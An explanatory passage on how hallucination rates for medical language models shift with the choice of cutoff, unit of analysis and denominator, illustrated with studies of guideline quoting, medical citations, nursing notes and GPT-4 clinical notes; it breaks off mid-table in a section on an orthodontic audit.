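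Errors that models make on their own may have a very different mix of grades. The researchers ran their best detector on summaries for 25 patients by Meditron-7B, a medical language model. It flagged 45 of 154 sentences (29%) and classed 38 of them as invented facts, which the record neither supports nor contradicts. Counting only contradictions would reduce the rate to 7 in 154, or less than 5%, a sixfold difference due entirely to the choice of cutoff. No doctor checked these flags, and the detector was poor at identifying invented facts in the artificial test, so neither percentage is a reliable estimate of how often Meditron-7B hallucinates.

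### Partial support in clinical answers

*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains a much larger set of graded judgments. The study tested whether models can support every clinical claim with a word-for-word quote, so that a doctor can check the answer without opening another document. The sources were four American guidelines: one from 2019 on preventing cardiovascular disease, one from 2025 on high blood pressure, and two from 2026 on cholesterol and diabetes. GPT-4o mini wrote 222 questions from 74 passages in these guidelines. For each passage, it wrote a direct question, one about an invented patient, and one about how to discuss the topic with a patient.

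Fourteen models from six companies answered the questions. They all received the same guideline sections and the same instructions, which asked for two or three short sentences with a short quote after each claim. The unit of analysis was a sentence with at least one checkable clinical claim, so one "claim" could make several points. Software checked that each quote really appeared in the guideline, allowing for small differences in formatting. A judge model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then read the question, the claim and its quotes and chose one of four verdicts:

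- **Fully supported:** the quotes support every point in the claim.
- **Partially supported:** the quotes support some of the points but not all.
- **Not supported:** the quotes support none of the points.
- **Contradicted:** the quotes conflict with at least one point, even if they support the others.

Two of the paper's authors labeled 70 claims without seeing the judge's verdicts. One agreed with the judge on 91% of the claims and the other on 89%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.86 and 0.81 respectively, and 0.85 between the two annotators. Whenever an annotator and the judge disagreed, the judge gave the lower rating. Of 30 claims the judge labeled partially supported, one annotator considered four fully supported and the other five. The strict rates are therefore probably a little too low.

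The judge assessed 7,049 claims that had at least one genuine quote. Summed across all 14 models, its verdicts were 3,902 fully supported, 3,027 partially supported, 118 not supported and 2 contradicted. About 45% of these claims fail under the strict cut, compared with less than 2% under the lenient cut. Of the claims that fail the strict cut, 96% have partial support.

Zhang and colleagues also sorted the partially supported and unsupported claims by what was wrong with them:

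- **Unsupported addition (87%):** the claim makes a point that the quote doesn't mention.
- **Strength inflation (9%):** the claim is firmer than the quote, as when "may consider" becomes "should".
- **Scope inflation (4%):** the claim extends a statement about a narrow group to a broader one.
- **Causal upgrade (under 1%):** the claim turns an association into a cause.

In one example of an unsupported addition, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day "from 12 weeks' gestation" to lower her risk of preeclampsia. The quote covered the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not when to start.

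The answering model may have made up a detail that is missing from its quote, or it may have read the detail in the guideline and not quoted it. To find out, Zhang and colleagues ran a recovery test on the partially supported claims with unsupported additions. The judge model searched the guideline sections that the answering model had read and copied out any passages that supported the claim. Software then checked that the copied text appeared in those sections. The table gives the results as a share of all claims, including those without a genuine quote, which count as failures.

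| Model | Pass the lenient cut | Pass the strict cut | Strict cut after the recovery test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 98.9% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.8% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.4% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 99.1% | 66.8% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 96.1% | 60.3% | 92.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.9% | 59.2% | 91.2% |
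| Claude Opus 5 | 97.7% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 36.4% | 86.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 88.5% | 36.3% | 81.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.3% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.0% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 50.7% | 21.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 31.8% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

The last three models often failed before the judge saw their claims, because they left out quotes or didn't copy them exactly. Among the other eleven, the strict rates range from 33% to 78%, while ten of the lenient rates are between 93% and 100%. A reader who saw only the lenient column would conclude that these models were almost equally good at the task.

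A reader who saw only the strict column could make a different mistake. For Claude Opus 5, 414 of 658 claims fail the strict cut, and the published counts show why:

- 316 had a quote that missed a detail, but the recovery test found support in the guideline sections.
- 54 overstated the strength, scope or causal meaning of the quote.
- 29 had a quote that missed a detail, and the recovery test found no valid support.
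- 13 had no genuine quote.
- 2 had quotes that supported no part of the claim.

About three-quarters of the failures are therefore cases of quoting too little. Calling the 63% failure rate for this model a strict "hallucination rate" would be very misleading, and Zhang and colleagues don't use that term. Their original instructions also asked for a short quote. When they asked instead for a quote that supports every point in the claim, the strict support rate for Claude Opus 5 rose from 37.1% to 54.0%. However, the recovery results depend on the same model that judged the claims, and the human annotators did not check them.

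The lenient cutoff has a worse flaw for medical purposes. It counts the 54 overstatements as supported because their quotes support part of the claim.

Zhang and colleagues emphasize that verifiability differs from clinical correctness, so a fully supported claim can still be wrong or unsafe, and one with a poor quote can be correct. They also chose favorable conditions, since every question came from a passage in the guidelines, and models might do worse on questions the guidelines don't answer.

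### When the cutoff changes the ranking

The strict cut can even favor a model whose quotes are more often useless. The following verdicts cover only claims with at least one genuine quote:

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully supported | 86 | 244 |
| Partially supported | 76 | 399 |
| Not supported | 33 | 2 |
| Contradicted | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 195 | 645 |
| Pass the strict cut | 44.1% | 37.8% |
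| Pass the lenient cut | 83.1% | 99.7% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 scores higher than Claude Opus 5 under the strict cut, although 33 of its 195 claims had no support from their quotes, compared with 2 of 645 for Claude Opus 5. The strict cut counts those 33 claims the same as a sentence about aspirin whose quote lacks the starting date. The lenient cut correctly separates the two models on this point, but its 99.7% for Claude Opus 5 does not show that a doctor could not fully check 399 of the claims from the quotes.

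Readers need both rates to calculate the share of claims with partial support, which is the difference between them. For Claude Opus 5, that share is 99.7% minus 37.8%, or 61.9%.

Much of Claude Haiku 4.5's lead comes from writing shorter sentences. Suppose a claim makes n separate points, and the quote has the same independent chance p of supporting each one. The claim passes the strict cut, which requires support for every point, with probability pⁿ. It passes the lenient cut, which requires support for at least one point, with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.8, a claim with one point has an 80% chance of passing either cut. A claim with three points has a 51% chance of passing the strict cut and a 99% chance of passing the lenient one. Longer claims look worse under the strict cut and better under the lenient one, even though the quotes are equally good.

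The results fit this pattern. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the strict rate falls from 47% for claims under 25 words to 31% for claims of 35 words or more, while the lenient rate rises from 80% to 93%. Most of Claude Haiku 4.5's claims were under 25 words, while more than half of Claude Opus 5's were 35 words or longer. If Claude Opus 5 had the same mix of claim lengths as Claude Haiku 4.5 and kept its own strict rate at each length, its overall strict rate would have been about 51%, higher than Claude Haiku 4.5's.

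Claude Haiku 4.5's lead is also unstable. Zhang and colleagues repeated the whole experiment twice, and their figures imply strict rates of about 47% and 44% for Claude Haiku 4.5, against 44% both times for Claude Opus 5. The difference in unsupported claims persisted in both repeats. With GPT-5 mini and Grok 4.3 as judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 also led under the strict cut in the first run, and both judged a far larger share of its claims to be unsupported than of Claude Opus 5's.

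Moving the cutoff doesn't always matter. *ConflictScore* (2026), a method for measuring how models handle conflicting evidence, normally counts partial support for a claim as support. When the researchers removed partial support from the instructions, accuracy at detecting conflicts on 100 examples went from 92% to 93%. A conflict here means that documents disagree about a claim, and a document that partly supports the claim may not disagree with one that fully supports it. The cutoff has a large effect when many claims have partial support and the result depends on how the evaluator counts them, as in the test of clinical quotes.

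### The statistical cost of two categories

Medical researchers similarly often reduce measurements such as blood pressure and cholesterol to "high" or "normal". Altman and Royston (2006) warn in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* that this discards information and makes real relationships harder to detect. Splitting a measurement at its median reduces statistical power by as much as discarding a third of the data would. For a normally distributed measurement and a small effect, the theoretical equivalent is losing 1 − 2/π, or about 36%, of the data.

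Altman and Royston raise two other objections. A cutoff makes people just above and just below it appear very different when they are nearly the same, and it hides large differences within each group. In a study of a liver disease, a model that used the exact level of bilirubin, a substance in the blood, explained 31% more of the variation than one that split patients at the median. They prefer to keep measurements continuous, but add that using four or five groups can lose fairly little information.

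Comparing language models by their share of hallucinated claims resembles comparing hospitals by their share of bad outcomes. In *Ordinal outcome analysis improves the detection of between-hospital differences in outcome*, Ceyisakar, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2021) simulated 250 hospitals that truly differed in quality. In one simulation, based on data from stroke patients, they measured recovery on a six-level ordered scale. To detect the same share of unusually good or bad hospitals, they needed about 73 patients per hospital with the full scale, 134 with a split into favorable and unfavorable outcomes, and 200 with a split that separated only death and the most severe disability from everything else.

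The last split was the most expensive because those outcomes were rarer. The lenient cut has the same weakness, since it marks under 2% of the claims in Zhang and colleagues' data. The size of the loss can be estimated with the proportional-odds model, a standard method for analyzing ordered grades. For small differences between two equally large groups, the information from a fixed number of claims is roughly proportional to

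1 − (p₁³ + p₂³ + p₃³ + p₄³),

where each p is the share of claims with one of the four grades. With the combined verdicts for all 14 models, the result is 0.751. The same formula with two categories gives 0.741 for the strict cut and 0.050 for the lenient cut. The strict cut therefore keeps about 99% of the information in the four grades, and the lenient cut about 7%.

The statisticians' main objection therefore seems not to apply to the strict cut. Almost all the claims had either full or partial support, so a cut between those two grades loses very little power. But the calculation assumes proportional odds, that is, that the odds of passing differ between two models by the same factor wherever the evaluator puts the cutoff. This assumption fails badly for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 5. Claude Haiku 4.5's odds of passing the strict cut are 1.3 times those of Claude Opus 5, but Claude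 Opus 5's odds of passing the lenient cut are about 65 times those of Claude Haiku 4.5.

An ordered analysis can also go wrong in such cases. According to the scoping review *Statistical analyses of ordinal outcomes in randomised controlled trials*, a treatment may do harm at some levels of a scale and good at others, and a single odds ratio can average these effects and show none. Two language models could look equal for the same reason. An evaluator can see the problem in the four counts but not in a summary number alone, even one from a graded scale.

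The median-split figure, a loss of "a third of the data", applies to a continuous measurement with a normal distribution. Nobody observes such a measurement here, and the judge's four verdicts partly reflect how many points a sentence contains, so the figure is not a good estimate of the loss. The objection about cases near the cutoff applies fully, because a claim that lacks one detail is much closer to full support than to none.

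The grades are probably not equally spaced either. Going from partial to full support may mean adding a date to a quote, whereas a claim with no support may need a different source. Averaging grades numbered 1 to 4 would treat these steps as equal. *Efficient design and analysis of randomized controlled trials in rare neurological diseases* explains that proportional-odds analysis avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the grades, not the distances between them.

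Few people would dispute that full support is better than partial support, or that partial support is better than none, but contradiction is harder to place in the order. Under Zhang and colleagues' rules, a claim with four correct points and one reversed dose counts as contradicted, which ranks it below a claim whose quotes are all irrelevant. That makes sense if the grade measures danger, but less so if it measures how much of the claim has support. Ceyisakar and colleagues suggest merging neighboring categories when people can't agree which is better. Only two of the 7,049 claims were contradicted, so merging them with the unsupported claims would barely change these results. But merging would remove a distinction that doctors need in discharge summaries, where a contradiction may be a wrong dose in a patient's record.

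Altman and Royston also advise researchers never to try several cutoffs and keep the one with the most convincing result, because this exaggerates differences and often produces false findings. A company that chose its cutoff for hallucination rates after seeing the verdicts could likewise report that 97.7% of Claude Opus 5's claims had support, while a competitor could report 37.1% from the same answers. Fixing the cutoff before judging begins prevents this, but the yes-or-no label still omits the degree of support.

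## How labels are added up into a rate

An evaluator can get several very different percentages from the same yes-or-no labels. Suppose a model writes three clinical notes and a judge checks every claim.

| Note | Claims | Unsupported claims | Rate for this note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

The evaluator could report any of these figures:

- **Rate per claim:** 3 unsupported claims ÷ 20 claims = 15%
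- **Mean rate per note:** (50% + 25% + 0%) ÷ 3 = 25%
- **Share of notes with an error:** 2 notes ÷ 3 notes = 67%
- **Errors per note:** 3 unsupported claims ÷ 3 notes = 1

The rate per claim weights every claim equally, so long notes influence it more. In the mean rate per note, each note has equal weight regardless of length, so the single error in the two-claim note has a large effect. The same calculations work for answers to medical questions and for longer documents such as discharge summaries.

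A doctor about to sign a note needs to know how likely it is to contain an error, which is the share of notes with at least one error. A hospital that wants to know how much correcting its staff will have to do needs the number of errors per note. The rate per claim makes it easier to compare outputs of different lengths, but it can fall even when the model makes just as many errors. If the model added ten trivially true claims to Note 3, such as the patient's name and the date of the visit, the rate per claim would drop from 15% to 10%, while the share of notes with an error and the number of errors per note would not change.

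Splitting the text more finely also tends to lower the rate. For example, the sentence "She takes 10 mg of amlodipine every morning for high blood pressure" contains one error if the correct dose is 5 mg. Its error rate is 100% if an evaluator counts sentences, but 25% if the evaluator counts the drug, dose, time and reason as separate claims.

### From claims to whole answers

There is a simple formula for converting a rate per claim into a share of answers, provided that errors are independent. Independence here means that an error in one claim makes an error in another claim neither more nor less likely. As with a claim that makes several points, the probabilities multiply. If each of the n claims in an answer has a probability p of being unsupported, all of them are supported with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim is

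1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Even a low rate per claim can therefore mean that many long answers contain an error:

| Rate per claim | 5 claims | 10 claims | 30 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 26% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 79% |
| 30% | 83% | 97% | Over 99.9% |

When errors cluster, fewer answers are affected, but each of those contains more errors. With five claims in every answer and 30% of all claims unsupported, the share of answers with an error can range from 30%, if those answers are entirely unsupported, to 100%, if the errors are spread evenly.

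### Clustering in cited answers

A study of medical citations provides a good test of the formula. Its published version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), evaluated seven models on 800 questions. For GPT-4o with web search, roughly 30% of statements and nearly half of responses had missing support, about the same as for GPT-4 in the 2024 version. With five independent statements per response, the formula would predict missing support in 83% of responses.

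The 2024 version gives the actual number of statements per answer. GPT-4 with web search averaged 6.18, so the formula predicts an even higher share than it does for five statements. The table compares the predictions with what Wu and colleagues found for all five models in that version. The other four models could not search the web.

| Model | Statements per answer | Unsupported statements | Answers with an unsupported statement, if independent | Answers with an unsupported statement, observed |
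|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 6.18 | 30.6% | 89.5% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4 | 4.22 | 57.8% | 97.4% | 77.3% |
| Claude v2.1 | 3.84 | 74.8% | 99.5% | 86.3% |
| Mistral Medium | 3.29 | 78.1% | 99.3% | 87.6% |
| Gemini Pro | 2.58 | 85.7% | 99.3% | 92.4% |

The observed share is lower than predicted for every model, and the gap is largest for GPT-4 with web search. Part of the gap could come from using an average length. If half the answers had two statements and half had ten, a 30% error rate per statement would affect 74% of the answers, compared with 88% if all had six. But uneven length could explain the gap for GPT-4 with web search only if nearly all the answers had one or two statements and a few were extremely long, so it is much more likely that the errors cluster in some of the answers.

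Unsupported statements cluster partly because the statements in an answer share the same sources. GPT-4 with web search gave no source in over 20% of its answers, even though the prompt asked for sources, and every statement in such an answer counts as unsupported. If these answers made up exactly 20% of the total and were of average length, they would account for 20 of the 30.6 percentage points. In the remaining answers, about 13% of statements would be unsupported. The formula would then predict that 59% of those answers had at least one unsupported statement, but the real figure would be about 32%. Missing sources therefore explain a lot of the clustering, though probably not all of it. For the models without web search, between 31% and 59% of links didn't work, and one dead link can likewise leave several statements unsupported.

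The rate also depends on the type of question. When Wu and colleagues based the questions on Mayo Clinic web pages, which are written for patients, nearly 80% of the answers from GPT-4 with web search were fully supported. For questions from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice, the share was around 30%. The overall figure was 54%, which is a poor estimate of the share for either set of questions.

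More than half of the answers had no unsupported statements, even though 30.6% of all statements were unsupported. The counts imply that roughly 2,270 unsupported statements fell in about 545 answers, or around four in each, whereas an even spread would put about two in every answer. The uneven spread is better for users if they can tell which answers to distrust, and an answer with no links is at least easy to spot.

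### A low average in nursing notes

The headline rate for nursing notes is low, but many more notes are affected than it suggests. In *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a system that turns nurses' dictation into notes at a hospital in Taiwan. The nurses speak a mixture of Mandarin and English. A speech recognition program transcribes the recording, and GPT-4o sorts the content into four fields: data, action, response and teaching. The nurse reviews the note before it goes into the hospital's records.

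The test used 327 recordings from routine care. GPT-4o also served as the judge, splitting each note into claims and checking them against a human transcript. Su and colleagues calculated the percentage of unsupported content in each note, then averaged these percentages. They did this for notes from three kinds of transcript: the human one, one from a speech recognition model trained on nurses' speech, and one from the same model without that training.

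The results also show how high the error rate was within the affected notes. Notes without errors have a rate of zero, so the mean rate for all notes equals the share of affected notes multiplied by the mean rate within them. For the human transcripts, the mean rate within affected notes was therefore 2.35% ÷ 8.56%, or about 27%.

| Transcript | Mean rate for all notes | Notes with unsupported content | Mean rate within those notes |
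|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2.35% | 28 (8.6%) | 27% |
| Trained speech recognition | 2.51% | 26 (8.0%) | 32% |
| Untrained speech recognition | 8.98% | 65 (19.9%) | 45% |

The human transcripts have the lower mean rate, but the trained speech recognition has fewer affected notes. Two reasonable measures can therefore rank the same systems in opposite orders, although the differences here are far too small to show that either is better.

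The 27% rate within the affected notes may reflect how short the notes are rather than severe clustering. The average recording contained 37 Chinese characters, four English words and three or four numbers. If a typical note has four claims, a single error makes 25% of it unsupported. If each of those claims independently had a 2.35% chance of error, 9.1% of notes would be affected, close to the observed 8.6%. For the untrained speech recognition, the same calculation gives 31%, well above the observed 20%. The gap would make sense if the program sometimes garbled a whole recording, producing several errors in one note. Four claims is only a guess, since Su and colleagues don't give the number. They also describe the unit inconsistently, as claims in their methods and as tokens (words, characters or pieces of words) in their results.

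Su and colleagues planned to count affected notes at two thresholds. The strict threshold counts a note if it has any unsupported content, and the relaxed one counts it only if less than 95% of its content is supported. In a note with fewer than 20 claims, one unsupported claim is enough to bring support below 95%, so the two thresholds can give different results only for notes with 20 or more claims.

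The abstract gives the hallucination rate as 2.51%, but 8.0% of the test notes contained something unsupported. By August 2025, nurses were using the system for 65,417 notes a month. If it performed as it did in the test, about 5,200 of those notes contained something unsupported before the nurses reviewed them. Readers could not calculate that estimate from the 2.51% rate.

### Longer answers with the same rate

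A model that writes more can have the same error rate as another and still give readers many more unsupported claims. In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 on 40 medical questions. They asked for citations in seven formats: five standard reference styles, a DOI alone, and a PMID (PubMed's article number) alone.

GPT-5 extracted the claims and their citations from each answer, and software looked up the citations in PubMed. The judge was Med-V1, a small language model that Jin and colleagues trained to decide whether an article supports a claim. It read only each article's title and abstract, and the researchers used a lenient cutoff.

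| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per answer, depending on the format | 5.1 to 7.4 | 18.6 to 36.3 |
| Unsupported claims among those with a citation found in PubMed, five standard styles | 42.8% to 55.8% | 44.9% to 53.0% |
| Supported claims per answer, depending on the format | 0.2 to 3.2 | 2.6 to 8.3 |

The rates are similar, but GPT-5's answers are several times longer. Human experts answering the same questions made 10.3 claims on average. The difference is clearest in the Vancouver style, the numbered format common in medical journals. In this style, GPT-5 made 36.3 claims per answer, 8.3 with support and 28 without confirmed support. GPT-4o made 3.2 supported claims and at most 4.2 others. GPT-5 gave readers more than twice as many supported claims, but also at least six times as many to check or discard.

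The 28 claims also show a problem with the denominator. They are 77% of GPT-5's claims in this style, yet its hallucination rate for the standard styles is never above 53%, because the published rate covers only claims whose citations the software found in PubMed. If a model invents a reference that matches no article, the claim is left out of the rate. Jin and colleagues report these failures separately as citation fabrication, although some of the missing references could be real books or web pages that PubMed doesn't list.

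When the models cited only PMIDs, the unsupported share rose to 96.3% for GPT-4o and 85.7% for GPT-5. Every PMID they gave belonged to some article, so the software excluded no claims. In one case, GPT-5 made a claim about skin moisturizers and gave the PMID of an article about imaging in keyhole surgery. An invented reference in a standard style would probably have matched nothing, and the software would have excluded the claim. Some of the increase therefore comes from counting fabricated citations that the other rates leave out. With DOIs, GPT-5's rate was only 47.5%, but most of the DOIs the models produced matched no article. The software excluded those claims, so this rate covers only a minority of GPT-5's claims.

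The choice of unit can matter even without such exclusions, as a comparison outside medicine shows. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart of results from ordinary ChatGPT use, gives three measures for each model. A slightly smaller share of claims were incorrect for the reasoning model o3 than for GPT-4o (12.7% against 12.9%), and o3 gave more correct claims per response (7.7 against 6.8). But slightly more of o3's responses contained a major incorrect claim (22.0% against 20.6%). A company could make either model look better by choosing which measure to publish.

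### What went into the 1.47%

The lowest hallucination rate that Khoruzhaya and colleagues cite is 1.47%, from a study of clinical notes by Asgari and colleagues. The rate is the share of note sentences that doctors marked as hallucinated, 191 of 12,999. Asgari and colleagues all worked for Tortus AI, which makes software that writes clinical notes. They tested a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the rate is weak evidence about current models.

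The transcripts came from PriMock, a public collection of mock primary care consultations. The 18 experiments used different prompts and procedures, each on 25 transcripts, for a total of 450 notes. Two doctors reviewed every note. They marked a note sentence as hallucinated if the transcript contained no evidence for it, and a transcript sentence as omitted if it was clinically relevant but missing from the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements. The review was large and careful by the standards of the field, with 50 doctors taking part at £5 per note.

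There are far fewer consultations than notes, however. Asgari and colleagues say that experiment 18 used a different dataset, ACI-Bench, but their total of 49,590 transcript sentences is exactly 18 times 2,755, as if they had counted the same 25 transcripts every time. If a consultation tends to cause a particular error, that error can recur across experiments. A standard calculation that treats all 12,999 sentences as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3% to 1.7%. The real uncertainty about GPT-4's performance on new consultations is considerably larger.

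The experiments also had very different results. Each row covers 25 notes:

| Experiment | Method | Hallucinations (major) | Omissions (major) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Structured prompt | 9 (4) | 138 (24) |
| 5 | The model lists the facts before it writes the note | 54 (25) | 235 (47) |
| 6 | First prompt for notes in a fixed data format | 4 (not given) | 191 (61) |
| 8 | Structured prompt with new style instructions | 8 (1) | 84 (10) |
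| 11 | Last prompt for notes in a fixed data format | 3 (2) | 54 (0) |

Experiment 5 produced only one in 18 of the notes but 54 of the 191 hallucinated sentences, or 28%. Without it, the overall rate would be about 1.1%. If notes were about equally long in every experiment, the rate was roughly 7.5% in experiment 5 and 0.4% in experiment 11. Asgari and colleagues rejected the method in experiment 5 because it made so many errors. The overall rate of 1.47% therefore averages methods the company would use with methods it would not, and it depends on how many poor methods the researchers happened to test.

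A prompt can have a low hallucination rate and still leave out important information. Experiment 6 had four hallucinations, fewer than experiment 8, but it had 61 omissions that could have changed a patient's care, compared with ten in experiment 8. Anyone choosing a prompt by hallucination rate alone would have preferred experiment 6 to experiment 8.

The pool also seems to include notes that GPT-4 did not write. In experiment 17, clinicians wrote the notes for comparison. In experiment 15, a model revised a "Bad SOAP" note, which contained many hallucinations and omissions, to test how many of these errors it could fix. The paper states that a language model generated all 450 notes, but 18 experiments of 25 notes add up to 450 only if these two are included. The effect on the rate is probably small, because the clinicians' notes had only slightly more hallucinations than the model's notes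 from experiment 8, and the revised notes had fewer major hallucinations than those from experiment 3. Still, a reader would reasonably assume that a hallucination rate for language models excludes human errors.

### Hallucinations and omissions on different denominators

Asgari and colleagues called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management, and minor otherwise. They also sorted the hallucinations into four types:

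- **Fabrication (82):** the note contains something the transcript doesn't, such as an urgent referral to the emergency department.
- **Negation (56):** the note denies something that came up in the consultation, as when it lists "no other significant symptoms" for a patient who felt tired and hot.
- **Contextual (33):** the note mixes up details, for instance by listing a recently missed dose of epilepsy medicine as part of the patient's past history.
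- **Causality (20):** the note invents a cause, such as chest pain that is "possibly stress related".

The major omissions included a two-pack-a-day smoking habit in a patient with chest pain and a doctor's instruction to call back if a pregnancy test was positive.

Of the 191 hallucinations, 84 (44%) were major, compared with 286 (16.7%) of the 1,712 omissions. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm. This is true of individual errors, since a hallucination was more than twice as likely to be major as an omission. But there were far more omissions, so the notes contained more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations.

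| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 191 | 1,712 |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Share of errors that were major | 44% | 16.7% |
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| All errors per 100 sentences | 1.47 | 3.45 |
| Major errors per 100 sentences | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| All errors per note | 0.42 | 3.80 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

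Major omissions are 3.4 times as common as major hallucinations per note, but slightly less common per sentence. This is because the per-sentence rates use different denominators. Hallucinations can only be in the note, so they are divided by its sentences, of which there were about 29 on average. The doctors looked for omissions in the transcript, so those are divided by its sentences, of which there were about 110. Using the transcript's sentences instead of the note's makes the omission rate almost four times smaller.

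The figures per note are the better basis for comparing the two kinds of error, because both then refer to one patient's consultation. On average, there was about one major hallucination for every five notes and two major omissions for every three. The transcript is also an odd denominator for omissions because it includes greetings, small talk and repeated questions that no good note would contain. A chatty consultation therefore lowers the omission rate without making the note more complete. The number of clinically relevant facts in each transcript would be a better denominator, but someone would have to count them.

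The sentence-level rate doesn't show how many notes are affected, because one note can have several errors. If each note had 29 independent sentences and the rate was 1.47%, the formula predicts that about 35% of notes would have at least one hallucination. The true share can't be higher than 42%, the figure if every hallucination were in a different note. It is probably below 35%, because so many of the errors came from experiment 5. A hospital would get very different impressions of the same results from "1.47% of sentences" and "up to about a third of notes".

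The same 286 major omissions have appeared as two different percentages. In the 2024 preprint, Asgari and colleagues gave them as 0.5%, their share of all transcript sentences. In the published paper, they are given as 16.7%, their share of all omissions. Both versions give major hallucinations as 44% of all hallucinations, so a reader of the preprint who compared 44% with 0.5% would think that major omissions hardly ever happened.

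The published paper also leaves the denominator unclear when it reports that major hallucinations were most common in the Plan section of the note (21%), followed by Assessment (10.5%) and Symptoms (5.2%). These percentages fit 40, 20 and 10 sentences out of the total of 191. They can't be shares of the 84 major hallucinations, because 5.2% of 84 is 4.4 sentences. If 191 is the denominator, 40 of the 84 major hallucinations, or nearly half, were in the Plan. That is much more worrying than 21%, because the Plan tells patients and other doctors what to do next.

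### The comparison with human notes

Asgari and colleagues suggest that careful prompting can bring errors below human levels. Their benchmark comes from Moramarco and colleagues, who in a 2022 study found an average of one error and four omissions in notes written by people. Those figures include errors of every severity, whereas Asgari and colleagues compare them with only the major errors in their two best experiments. The table adds the totals for a fairer comparison:

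| Notes | Errors or hallucinations per note | Omissions per note |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 8, major only | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Experiment 8, all | 0.32 | 3.36 |
| Experiment 11, major only | 0.08 | 0 |
| Experiment 11, all | 0.12 | 2.16 |
| Human notes in the 2022 study, all | 1 | 4 |

GPT-4 still does better, but for omissions in experiment 8 the advantage shrinks from tenfold to about 16%. The comparison also favors the model because the researchers refined their prompts over many rounds on the same 25 consultations and then picked the two best results. The same prompts would probably do somewhat worse on new consultations.

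Experiment 17 is a more direct test because reviewers in the same study assessed the clinicians' notes. The clinicians' notes had slightly more major hallucinations but fewer omissions than the model's notes from experiment 8. Experiment 8 had only one major hallucination in 25 notes, so a couple of sentences could account for a slight difference.

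## How serious the counted errors are

A reader who knows the cutoff and the unit of analysis behind a hallucination rate still doesn't know what the errors could do to a patient. A wholly invented detail can be harmless, and a small overstatement can change treatment:

| | Little or no clinical consequence | Could change the patient's care |
|---|---|---|
| No support | A consultation summary reports that the patient's wife was vomiting, which nobody mentioned | A discharge summary lists a disease that the patient doesn't have |
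| Partial or indirect support | A summary of a phone call describes the patient as stable, which the caller never said but the vital signs show | A summary of a phone call lists a drug as given, when the caller said only that it was ready |

In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer*, Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o summarize 31 calls about patients with a suspected heart attack. The doctors who rated the summaries marked them down for reasonable inferences that nobody had stated on the call, such as that a patient was stable. Several times, a summary recorded a drug as given when the caller had only considered it or had it ready. Doctors at the receiving hospital could then skip a dose that the patient still needs. Wrenn and colleagues point out that these doctors can interpret vital signs for themselves, but the summary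 contains nothing that would help them check whether the patient received a drug.

A strict cutoff would mark all four claims in the table as hallucinated. A lenient cutoff would mark the two in the top row and accept the two in the bottom row, including the one about the drug the patient never received. No cutoff based on support can separate the left column from the right.

Reiter (2025) argues that a yes-or-no definition of hallucination is too simple, mainly because it ignores how serious each error is. Other fields grade errors by severity. A standard method for evaluating machine translation classifies errors as major, minor or neutral, and researchers who study tourism texts sort errors by their effect on the business. Reiter's argument doesn't rule out yes-or-no labels, since an evaluator can ask a second yes-or-no question about consequences, as Asgari and colleagues did when they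 divided errors into major and minor.

Reiter also wants to count statements that are true but misleading. One example is a basketball report that credits a player with 15 points right after praising the other team's top scorer, so readers assume the two were teammates. A medical equivalent would be a note that says "He has chest pain. His ECG was normal" when the ECG is from last year. The record fully supports both sentences, but a doctor could wrongly conclude that someone had checked the man's heart today.

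A severity scale also has to measure the right thing. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) scored answers to general-knowledge questions from 0 (correct) to 4. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B had the same error rate, 58.6%, but in the upper part of the scale, errors became about 4.5 times rarer with each extra point for DeepSeek-V3.2 and about 13 times rarer for Ministral-14B. This supports the idea that equal error rates can hide differences in severity. But the scale reserves its highest scores for confident invention, so the error about the vomiting wife would probably score higher than the error about the drug that was never given.

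### An audit of orthodontic advice

Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, measured both hallucination and clinical consequence in the same answers. They asked five models 100 questions about orthodontics, without web search. Forty-five of the questions included something invented, such as a brand of braces or an index for measuring the skull. The invention was the subject of 20 questions and a detail in 25 otherwise realistic ones. The main advantage of this design is that no expert has to decide whether a detailed description of a nonexistent treatment is correct.

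The unit of analysis was the whole answer. Allaf and Ozcan sorted the errors into three tiers according to what a clinician might do after reading them:

| Tier | Errors included | Answers (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
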